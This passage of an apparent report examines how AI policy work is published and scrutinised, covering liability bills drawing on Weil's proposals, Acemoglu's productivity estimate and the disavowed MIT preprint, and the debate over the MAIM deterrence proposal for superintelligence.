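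| AI-written text | Not as main author; disclosure of help optional | Not as main author; disclosure expected | Proofreading only; detector run on every submission |

*War on the Rocks* has the strictest selection. It rejects about 95 per cent of pitches and submissions and wants authors with direct experience of their subject, such as military or government service or a record of peer-reviewed work. It no longer accepts work from students without other relevant experience, and it promises little to authors who want to publish quickly.

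Its advice on rebuttals would have ruled out Weil's reply as written. Under that advice, a rebuttal should make sense to someone who hasn't read the original and avoid going through the opponent's claims one at a time. This probably makes for a better magazine, but Weil's point-by-point reply is easier to check against the original article.

*Lawfare* is the most flexible on length. The article by van der Merwe and colleagues is well over 4,000 words long, far above the usual maximum. The magazine asks for at least 90 days of exclusive publication, after which authors can republish elsewhere with credit. This suits academics who want to reuse their work. LawAI, for example, reposted both of Weil's *Lawfare* articles on its site.

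*AI Frontiers* describes what it wants from articles more openly than how it checks them. Its *Publish an Article* page invites experts to upload a piece and recommends explaining the idea aloud to an outsider before writing it. According to its *About* page, editors select articles for important ideas and accessible writing.

None of the three outlets in the table mentions a lawyer's review before publication, and editing for readability doesn't catch every mistake. The SB 1047 article, as reposted by LawAI, misspells the name of the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, and says punitive damages can deal with "insurable" risks, when Weil's argument is about uninsurable ones. The *Noema* essay makes the same mistake about insurability in a different passage. A law review's cite-check might have caught these errors.

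Unlike many academic journals, these outlets don't depend on subscriptions. *Lawfare* is a non-profit that is free to read and takes donations, according to its About page. *Tech Policy Press* lists its grants by year, including money from the MacArthur, Knight and Ford foundations in 2025, and says that donors have no influence over what it publishes. It does not pay contributors. *AI Frontiers* is supported by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that organised a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. It still published Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school who supported the proposed federal moratorium on state AI rules.

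Weil answered Frazier there on 12 June 2025 with *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), which argues that liability is well suited to a field where experts disagree about the danger, because a victim can sue without any prior agreement on the risk. The article does not discuss punitive damages. Harvard College (2026) listed them in the announcement of a talk Weil gave in February 2026, so Weil had not given them up.

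### State bills in Rhode Island and New York

In the same article, Weil mentions having helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, and official documents support this. Weil's *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (2025), submitted on 11 February 2025, backs the House version and reuses the SUV example from *Noema*. A press release of 4 March, Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), quotes Weil in support. These documents do not show whether the sponsors found Weil through a magazine article, the paper or a personal contact.

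The bill takes up only part of Weil's proposal. It would make developers liable when an AI system harms someone other than its user by doing something that would be a tort if a person did it, provided the user neither intended nor could have foreseen it. The participants in the drug trial could probably recover their $10 million. They could not claim $2 billion for the catastrophe that didn't happen, because the bill provides no punitive damages for unrealised risk. On 18 March 2025, a Senate committee recommended holding the bill for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025).

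Representative Lauren Carson and three colleagues introduced a new version of Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) in February 2026. Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) no longer limits claims to people who weren't using the system, but it gives developers a much stronger defence. Under the 2025 bill, a developer could escape strict liability by showing that its system had met the standard of care expected of a human doing the same job. Under the new bill, the same proof also defeats ordinary negligence claims. Some victims could therefore be worse off than under current law, for example if a developer carelessly skipped a cheap safety fix but its system still performed as well as a person.

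New York's bill shares much of its wording with Rhode Island's. Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the bill, New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), in June 2025. Its clause on whether an AI system can have a mental state matches Rhode Island's almost word for word. The bill applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. The shared wording suggests a common source text, but the bill doesn't name Weil, and the wording alone can't show who wrote that text or how it reached New York. The bill was in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025).

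### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, on 24 July 2026. Its web page, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), names Alex Tsalidis as the author. The bill would make developers of the largest models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers who release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, would stay liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Companies that only use the model would be exempt, and developers could not pass their liability on to them by contract.

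Neither the bill nor the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary (2026) names Weil or cites the paper. Both treat frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as Weil does, but that legal category is much older than the bill or Weil's paper. The Future of Life Institute (2024) had already asked Congress for strict liability on this ground in June 2024, five months after Weil's paper. A connection is therefore possible, but none is documented.

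A bill's origin is sometimes easier to establish. The privacy group EPIC (2026) says an Illinois bill on chatbot liability is based on a section of the group's model bill. This is EPIC's own account, but it identifies both texts, so anyone can compare them.

The institute's bill also lacks the punitive damages for near misses and the insurance requirement that Weil proposed for the worst cases. Strict liability would give a large company a reason to prevent a $1 billion accident, which it could pay for, but the company could not pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe. The drug trial, with 100 injuries and $10 million in losses, would fall below the bill's threshold. Weil's objection to Anthropic's letter applies here too, because the bill makes developers pay only after a catastrophe, when the largest claims may be impossible to collect.

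## Economics working papers and an estimate of AI's effect on productivity

Economists usually publish a paper twice, first as a working paper and later in a journal. Two of the main outlets for working papers are NBER, which issues work by economists it has selected in advance, and SSRN, which takes papers from almost anyone after a light screening.

### Who can post a paper

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) is a private American non-profit with more than 1,900 affiliated economists. It issues about 1,200 working papers a year, roughly 25 every Monday, and emails the list to more than 50,000 subscribers. NBER doesn't have the papers peer-reviewed, and relies instead on choosing its affiliates carefully. It appoints about 65 a year from more than 350 nominees, all of whom must work mainly at a North American college or university. Affiliates can co-write papers with outsiders,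 including employees of AI companies.

Authors must disclose any financial interest in their subject and may not recommend policies. NBER's *Working Papers* extends the ban to "normative judgments about policies" but allows results on what a policy does. An economist could estimate how many jobs a tax on AI would save, but could not call for the tax. A resolution of NBER's board makes the president responsible for an internal review, with a yearly report to the board. The review keeps out policy recommendations but does not check for mistakes.

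Papers become free to everyone after 18 months. Before that, US government employees such as Senate aides, journalists, residents of low-income countries and people at subscribing universities can read them for free. Everyone else, including officials in Brussels without a subscription, gets three free papers a year.

SSRN belongs to the scientific publisher Elsevier and hosts over 1.5 million preprints, including the draft of "Law-Following AI". Anyone with a free account can submit a paper in English that names its authors and their affiliations. Companies and think tanks can't be listed as authors, so their reports must list individual people. SSRN's submission guidelines exclude coursework, news articles, how-to guides and "frameworks". The last category could rule out much AI governance research if staff interpret the term broadly. SSRN doesn't give reasons for rejections or accept appeals.

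SSRN's staff screen papers for plagiarism, false authorship, fabricated data and undisclosed AI use, according to *How has research integrity impacted preprints on SSRN?*. These checks can catch some fraud, but they don't test whether an argument is right.

In 2023, SSRN's policy, *What is SSRN's policy on the use of generative AI*, allowed authors to use AI only to improve readability and language. The August 2026 version, *What is SSRN's Policy on the Use of Generative AI by Authors?*, also allows them to use AI to help find literature and gather information. Authors must disclose any material use, check everything the AI produced and take responsibility for it, and they can't list an AI system as an author. SSRN may close the accounts of people who hide substantial AI use or submit too many papers.

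A rise in AI-generated submissions has also affected what SSRN accepts. According to *Can I submit a previously published paper to SSRN?*, since April 2026 it has refused finished, peer-reviewed articles in computer science, engineering, healthcare and the life sciences. It still accepts most published work in law, economics and finance. SSRN may therefore accept or refuse a published article on AI governance, depending on how it classifies the article. NBER's description of its series doesn't mention AI-written text.

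### How Acemoglu reached 0.66 per cent

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, issued *The simple macroeconomics of AI* as an NBER paper that year, and the journal *Economic Policy* later published it. Acemoglu (2024) estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity in America by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. The bank Goldman Sachs had forecast that AI would add 1.5 per cent to US productivity growth every year.

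The estimate uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result in economics. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is roughly those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average cost saving.

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI | 20% | GPT-4's ratings of job tasks, weighted by wages |
| Part of it that AI can do profitably within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
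| Share of the economy affected | 4.6% | 20% × 23% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | Average of two experiments |
| Labour's share of total costs | 53.5% | Industry statistics |
| Saving in total costs | 14.4% | 27% × 53.5% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 4.6% × 14.4% |

The 23 per cent figure is probably the least secure input. It comes from research on software that interprets images, and Acemoglu applies it to language models for lack of a better figure, though he admits that the step is "not an innocuous" one. If AI became cheap enough to do all the exposed work profitably, the figure would rise to 100 per cent and the same formula would give a gain of about 2.9 per cent.

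The 27 per cent is the average from two experiments. In one, people with ChatGPT finished writing tasks 40 per cent faster, and in the other, an AI tool made customer service staff about 14 per cent faster. Acemoglu leaves out a third experiment because its task suited the AI tool unusually well. Programmers with an AI assistant finished that task 55.8 per cent faster, and including the result would raise the gain to 0.89 per cent.

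Acemoglu then lowers the estimate to allow for tasks that are hard for AI to learn. Easy tasks, such as keeping service records for equipment, have clear rules for succeeding and a simple measure of success. Hard tasks include diagnosing a patient and advising a client. Nobody had measured the savings on hard tasks, so Acemoglu assumes they are 7 per cent of labour costs, half the figure for customer service.

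A research assistant sorted some tasks by hand into easy and hard, then used them to train an algorithm, which classed about 73 per cent of the exposed work as easy. The algorithm gave a 67 per cent chance that writing up climate research is an easy task, which Acemoglu thinks understates its difficulty. Easy tasks make up 3.3 per cent of GDP and hard ones 1.3 per cent. Multiplying each share by its saving and adding the results gives an estimated productivity gain of 0.53 per cent.

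GDP would grow by somewhat more, because companies would also invest in equipment. Acemoglu puts the total increase over ten years at 0.93 to 1.16 per cent if investment rises modestly, and 1.4 to 1.56 per cent if it booms.

Acemoglu calls 0.66 per cent an upper bound because companies adopt new technology slowly and reorganising around it is expensive. In 2019, fewer than 1.5 per cent of US businesses had invested in AI. But the bound covers only the effects in the formula, which are AI taking over tasks and AI helping people do them. It leaves out new kinds of work, improvements to tasks that machines already do, and any acceleration of science. In *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critic on LessWrong objected that the paper claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but omits the most important channels. This is a fair criticism of how people have used the number, although the body of the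 paper lists the omissions.

The estimate is now outdated because the experiments behind it tested tools such as GPT-3.5, which much more capable systems have since replaced.

### What changed before the journal printed it

In April 2024, before NBER issued Acemoglu's paper, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), quoted a draft that put the maximum productivity gain at 0.71 per cent. The abstract of the NBER version gives 0.66 per cent, or 0.53 per cent after allowing for hard tasks, and the journal version has the same figures.

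Review may still have improved the paper, since comments can change an argument without changing its main result. Acemoglu thanks two discussants and the participants at a conference held by the journal. But some errors remained after review. The published article multiplies 2 per cent by 0.36 and gives the answer as 0.072 per cent, although it correctly gives 0.72 per cent elsewhere. It also once gives the share of GDP affected as 0.046 per cent instead of 4.6 per cent. Neither error affects the main estimate.

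People can keep citing an estimate after it has been revised. In a June 2026 *Fortune* article, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote that Acemoglu expected a gain of roughly 0.55 per cent. That figure came from the April 2024 draft and had been revised to 0.53 per cent two years before the article appeared. The difference is trivial here, but a larger correction could be missed in the same way.

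### Who used the estimate before publication

MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* dates the article to the journal's August 2024 issue, while NBER lists it under 2025. *DealBook*, a *New York Times* newsletter, discussed the working paper before either date, on 13 July 2024, under the title "What if the AI Boosters are Wrong?", according to MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *New York Times DealBook* (2024).

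Use by official bodies is harder to date. Slides by Dabla-Norris, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, include a chart of predicted output gains that lists "Acemoglu (2024)" among its sources, which could refer to either the working paper or the article. SUERF's *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation*, a policy note from a European network of central bankers and economists, cites the paper as forthcoming in *Economic Policy*. The note therefore seems to rely on the text before the journal published it, but SUERF is not a government body. These references show that policy economists knew of the estimate, but they do not show that it changed a decision.

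The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, took a more hopeful view of similar evidence in June 2024. Its *Annual Economic Report 2024* (2024) discussed the gains from AI for customer service staff, professional writers and programmers, and concluded that AI is "poised to increase productivity growth". This is compatible with Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.66 per cent increase, but a central banker who read only the BIS report would have quite different expectations from one who read only Acemoglu.

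Other economists have since reused the method with new inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but assumes that AI affects more occupations and has a larger effect on them. It also adds an adoption timeline based on how quickly businesses took up the commercial web and cloud computing. Including more occupations raises the estimate because the share of the economy affected is one of the two numbers in the formula. People who think 0.66 per cent is far too low can still use Acemoglu's paper by replacing the inputs they disagree with.

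### The preprint that MIT disavowed

Acemoglu left out AI's effect on science because large advances there did not seem likely within ten years. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a second-year doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a preprint on arXiv that appeared to offer evidence of such an effect. "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation" studied the introduction of an AI discovery tool to more than a thousand workers at a materials laboratory, according to Slashdot's summary. It reported a large rise in discoveries and productivity, but less happy staff.

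*The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* soon covered the paper, and Acemoglu called it "fantastic", according to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*. David Autor, another well-known MIT economist, also praised it. Toner-Rodgers had thanked both professors in a footnote and submitted the paper to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading economics journal.

The preprint may also have reached Congress. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a Congressional Research Service report on generative AI and work, published on 27 March 2025, among its sources on the case. This suggests that the report used the preprint, but doesn't show how much the report relied on it.

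In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science took concerns about Toner-Rodgers's paper to Acemoglu and Autor, according to TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI's productivity benefits*. They alerted MIT, which began a confidential review in early February. On 16 May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. Toner-Rodgers had left MIT by then. The university cited student privacy law and did not explain what was wrong with the data.

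MIT contacted the journal and asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. MIT understood that only an author could request a withdrawal, and Toner-Rodgers had not done so despite being told to. Acemoglu and Autor said in the same statement that they were speaking publicly because the paper was affecting discussions and forecasts even though no journal had published it.

The correction reached some of the same readers. *The Wall Street Journal*, which had reported the findings, also reported how the doubts arose, and technology sites spread MIT's statement widely. But about four months passed between the first complaint and the public warning. Anyone who cited the paper in that period, as the Congressional Research Service may have done in March, could not have known that MIT was investigating it. MIT had good reasons to keep a student's case confidential, but a neutral notice that the data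 were under review might have protected readers without announcing a verdict. A withdrawal notice also does not automatically reach people who have already saved the PDF or copied its figures into a briefing.

Readers did not wait for peer review, which had not failed, since the journal had not published the paper. NBER probably wouldn't have issued the paper from Toner-Rodgers alone, because its affiliates are established academics, not students. But selecting authors carefully gives little protection against bad data from an author who has already been accepted.

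Acemoglu's estimate is also easier to check, because its inputs come from named studies and government statistics. A sceptic can replace the 23 per cent figure and quickly redo the sum. Nobody could check Toner-Rodgers's result without access to the data. An official with no time to investigate could reasonably have used Acemoglu's working paper as a rough guide, but should have waited for someone else to examine the laboratory's records before relying on the preprint.

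### Where policy judgments go when recommendations are banned

NBER doesn't allow its papers to make policy recommendations. This is useful because a legislator who wants to subsidise AI and one who wants to restrict it can both cite the same estimate without endorsing its author's politics. But an author's policy views can still affect the assumptions behind the estimate.

Acemoglu has argued in earlier work that AI would do more good if companies used it to create new tasks for workers. These might include helping electricians diagnose faults or teachers adapt lessons to particular pupils. The 0.66 per cent estimate excludes all gains from new tasks, even though such tasks were important for electricity and the internet. Acemoglu gives three reasons in the journal version: the gains are hard to measure, they may depend on new institutions and regulations, and the industry is concentrating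 on automation and on making money from personal data. He considers the industry's priorities a more important reason than the difficulty of measurement.

That is a forecast a reasonable economist could make about what companies will do. It is also the main premise of Acemoglu's case for changing the industry's direction. According to the article, larger gains "will remain elusive unless there is a fundamental reorientation of the industry". The sentence doesn't recommend any policy, so it might well pass NBER's test, but most readers could work out what Acemoglu wants.

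Acemoglu also treats new tasks unevenly. He tries to quantify harmful ones, such as manipulative advertising and cyberattacks, using an experiment on social media. Students in the experiment would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram, but also $19 a month to get everyone they knew off the platforms. Applying that ratio to activities worth 2 per cent of GDP gives a welfare loss of 0.72 per cent. Acemoglu calls this calculation very speculative and keeps it separate from the main estimate. The abstract mentions harmful new tasks but not that the main estimate excludes useful ones.

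Press coverage then leaves out most of the remaining conditions. In *Fortune*, Lichtenberg described the 0.55 per cent as what AI "will actually deliver" over the next decade. In the paper, the equivalent figure is an upper limit on two kinds of gain, and it assumes that companies keep their current priorities. NBER gives journalists free access to new papers, so it can expect many people to first see an estimate in a headline, even though it can't control what newspapers write.

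Unlike NBER, SSRN doesn't ban policy recommendations, so O'Keefe and colleagues could post their legal analysis there together with the duties they wanted the law to impose. Readers of that draft knew what its authors were arguing for and could be suitably wary. NBER's readers have to infer an author's preferences from the assumptions, which is easy for another economist but hard for a legislative aide. Requiring abstracts to state what an estimate leaves out would probably help the aide more than NBER's ban does.

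## Security journals and the proposal to deter a race to superintelligence

Security journals publish research on war, deterrence and statecraft, mostly by political scientists and historians. Three of the best known are *International Security*, the *Journal of Strategic Studies* and the *Texas National Security Review*, all of which are peer-reviewed. Probably the most widely discussed proposal on AI and deterrence appeared in none of them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the major powers can deter one another from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close.

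Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call their proposal to deter a race to superintelligence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI.

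### The argument, premise by premise

Hendrycks restated the argument six months later with a colleague, Adam Khoja. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, set it out, it has roughly five steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate every other state. It could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even disable their nuclear forces.
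2. A state that built superintelligence and lost control of it would endanger everyone, including its rivals.
3. Rivals would therefore fear for their survival whether or not the builder kept control, and promises of good behaviour wouldn't reassure them.
4. They could do something about it. AI projects need enormous data centres that are hard to hide or bury, the best chips come from fragile supply chains, and security at most AI companies is lax.
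5. Since every state can foresee the sabotage, none will make an open bid for dominance.

The first step depends heavily on what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. The United States and China may be only months apart in AI, but if research began to run at machine speed, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability.

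Sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. To keep the system stable, states would discuss which projects alarm them, let rivals verify how their data centres are being used, and avoid hardening those data centres so much that nobody could disable them. The strategy has three parts: deterrence, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

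It is not always clear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. The paper's abstract says that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture". *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version for the general public in Time, says that states may soon enter such a dynamic and predicts that it will become the default. The article also sets out what the United States must do to make MAIM work. The difference matters because states have to plan around a credible threat of sabotage if they already face one, but can still choose whether to help create one if they don't.

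### Why it appeared outside the journals

Speed and audience probably explain the choice. The three released a short version on the paper's own website and, on 7 March 2025, put a longer "expert version" on arXiv, which screens papers but doesn't referee them. In its publicity for the paper, the Center for AI Safety quoted a supporter who wanted policymakers to put the strategy into action. Hendrycks also presented it in the centre's newsletter and on the Alignment Forum. By 20 March he was discussing it on a *Lawfare* podcast, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025). Four days later, *Time* published Hendrycks and Schmidt's *A Cold War Model for AI* (2025). It opens with the recent release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and a refereed article could not have followed the news so closely.

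A security journal would probably have asked for a different paper, because only about 3 of the 52 references in the expert version are to refereed journals in international relations or political science, where scholars have debated preventive war and deterrence for decades. Referees might also have objected to the catchy name. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* remarks on how well acronyms that recall the nuclear standoff catch the public's attention.

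The paper did have expert readers before publication. Hendrycks and colleagues thank Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, a research organisation that has long worked on nuclear strategy. Six days after the paper reached arXiv, Rehman and his RAND colleagues Mueller and Mazarr published a critical commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). A journal referee with the same objections could have delayed publication until Hendrycks and colleagues answered them.

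### Knowing when to strike

A state that intends to sabotage a rival's project just in time must know how far along it is. Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, later summarised its objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that intelligence on a rival's AI would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. The commentary had warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

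Three weeks after RAND, Wildeford and Delaney pointed out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state could reach superintelligence in small steps, none of which looks worth going to war over. They added that it might also hide its data centres or spread the work over many sites.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, argues that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish work it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see it. Abecassis also thinks that fully automated AI research is far too late a trigger for sabotage, because the step from permitted work to a decisive weapon could be very short, and would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or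 their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can observe. An earlier line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, argues that states could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. In one hypothetical case, the United States sees China stockpile chips for a national cloud computing service and mistakes this for a sprint to superintelligence. A state could also count chips and data centres but miss a better algorithm, and DeepSeek's cheap but capable model had surprised American officials that January. If each side fears that the other is about to strike, both have a reason to strike first. Spying doesn't solve the problem, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its work too.

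Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without precise lines. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. They add that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act.

The power grid example is a good answer to the complaint about vague thresholds but a poor answer to Arnold, because a blackout is obvious to everyone, whereas a company could automate its research without any outward sign. The reply also conflicts somewhat with the paper's warning about recursion. MAIM works best if recursion takes somewhere between days and years. If it takes years, rivals may have time to catch up, which weakens the case for sabotage, and if it takes days, sabotage may come too late.

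### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Rehman and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage might not deter states even if everyone believed it. A state that gives in loses its superintelligence project, while one that carries on has some chance of finishing first and loses the same project if it is sabotaged. Racing is therefore the better choice unless sabotage harms the state more than losing the project would.

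Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can be tied to the riskiest methods, such as automated research. This is a fairly strong reply, because a state that gave up only those methods could keep its other AI work, while a state that persisted might lose whole data centres. But such a threat pushes a rival towards slower methods without stopping it from building superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this but say MAIM can be useful even if a determined state carries on.

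Sabotage might also do only limited damage. A commenter on Hendrycks's Alignment Forum post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, thought cyberattacks could disable data centres for days or weeks at most, and noted that there are dozens of large sites. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers can restore a corrupted training run from an earlier saved copy. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. Abecassis admits that this is a small sample, and players in a game may not behave as governments would.

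Physical attacks might do more, but they are much more dangerous. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Even a cyberattack could be risky. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging one with nuclear weapons, so China might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

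The danger could grow with time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage infeasible, leaving only the threat of missile strikes. A government that wanted to signal alarm would then have no milder step to take first. This is presumably why Hendrycks and colleagues want states not to harden their data centres too much. But they also propose a nonproliferation policy that is supposed to protect against terrorists and criminal gangs, who would benefit from the same weak security.

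### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, visible attacks, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether it has the other three: a state's ability to retaliate after being hit, retaliation that succeeds, and weapons that stay under control.

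Hendrycks and Khoja say this applies the wrong test. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it disrupts a rival's project before the project becomes dangerous, much as the United States has tried to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. A state therefore needs neither a surviving arsenal nor proof of who sabotaged its project. The reply preserves the logic of MAIM but gives up most of the reassurance the nuclear comparison offered. The Iranian case is also unequal, since Iran could not answer with nuclear weapons, while China and the United States both could.

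The mathematics of a nuclear standoff shows why the difference matters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large the prize must be before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. The threshold is

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and I is a cost the attacker pays either way. Suppose that D is 100 and I is negligible. With an even chance of success, the prize must be worth at least 100. If the enemy protects its missiles so well that the chance falls to one in ten, the threshold rises to 900. Secure missiles on both sides therefore make waiting the sensible choice.

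A race to superintelligence has no such safeguard in this model. A state that waits is dominated if its rival succeeds, and both are ruined if the rival loses control of the system. This supports the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that states won't remain passive, but it gives no reason to expect a stable balance.

Mazarr takes the point furthest, arguing that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. The nuclear peace rested on each side's inability to win by striking first, whereas MAIM would make the constant threat of a first strike official policy. Mazarr wants the two powers to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to protect, disperse and hide their data centres, which is nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Another RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), also proposes making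 the AI industry more resilient.

Much of this disagreement is about the pace of AI progress. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so that no single moment offers total dominance. If he is right, MAIM addresses a problem that won't arise. But if recursive self-improvement could produce a sudden leap, a government that thought a rival was about to gain total dominance would have a strong reason to break a promise not to attack.

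In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney later tried to put odds on the argument. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would then carry out effective sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that America would back down in response. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM delays AI by at least six months. But Delaney counts sabotage as effective only if it causes a six-month delay, so the chance of the delay is the product of the first two figures, 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that America also backs down. Both figures leave out the best outcome for deterrence, in which the threat alone is enough and China never has to attack.

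### Where the replies appeared

| Date | Reply | Outlet |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2025 | Rehman and colleagues | RAND commentary |
| 2 April 2025 | Wildeford and Delaney | Newsletter |
| 11 April 2025 | MIRI | Institute's website |
| July 2025 | *Against racing to AGI* | Preprint |
| 14 August 2025 | Arnold, in AI Frontiers | Online magazine |
| 22 September 2025 | Hendrycks and Khoja | Online magazine |
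| December 2025 | *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Preprint |
| 27 April 2026 | Frelinger and Mueller | RAND paper |

None of these texts first appeared in a leading security journal. The closest to an exception is the RAND commentary, which the specialist journal *Superintelligence – Robotics – Safety & Alignment* also published in 2025. Academic authors still rely on the informal replies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a preprint from October 2026, cites MIRI's blog, the RAND commentary, a RAND working paper and Wildeford and Delaney's newsletter.

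Political scientists wrote about the subject outside the security journals. In 2025, RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of commissioned papers. Its contributors include James Fearon, well known for his work on why states fight wars they would rather avoid. Perry World House also published Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), which contrasts MAIM with more cautious views.

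Slow refereeing may explain some of the gap, but nineteen months should have been enough for at least one or two articles. Editors may find superintelligence too speculative, or scholars may see little point in spending a year on a reply when others have already published the main objections. Critics had raised the problems of detection, escalation and the nuclear analogy within five weeks, and later replies mostly developed these objections.

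Informal publication did less to make anyone resolve a disputed point. Hendrycks and Khoja chose which objections to answer, and answered them in *AI Frontiers*, which Hendrycks edits and the Center for AI Safety funds. The magazine was open to opponents, and had published Arnold's criticism five weeks earlier. But no independent editor could ask Hendrycks and Khoja how a state would detect automated research inside a rival's company.

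### A refereed article on AI and war

The slower route can produce papers like "Prediction and Judgment", by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, which *International Security* published in its Winter 2021/22 issue. Goldfarb and Lindsay treat AI as a cheap way of making predictions, but a military decision also requires data, and judgement about which outcomes are worth pursuing.

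Armed forces can automate a task when the data are good and the goals are clear, as in some logistics and office work. If the goals are clear but the data are poor, they may automate it too soon. If the data are good but the goals are disputed, people and machines have to work together. Combat still depends on people because it often has poor data and disputed goals. Easier prediction therefore makes human judgement more valuable, and gives enemies a reason to corrupt the data or confuse the people making the judgements.

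This framework is more careful than anything in the early exchange over MAIM, and a reader can apply it to one military task at a time. Its weakness is that it defines AI as a tool for prediction. That definition fits the systems of 2021 better than the automated scientists that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind, which would choose their own experiments and design weapons. If such systems can also supply judgement, the article's main conclusion no longer follows. Mazarr is closer to the article's view, doubting that even very intelligent AI would bring quick gains in strategic decision-making, which is too complex and depends too much on what other people do.

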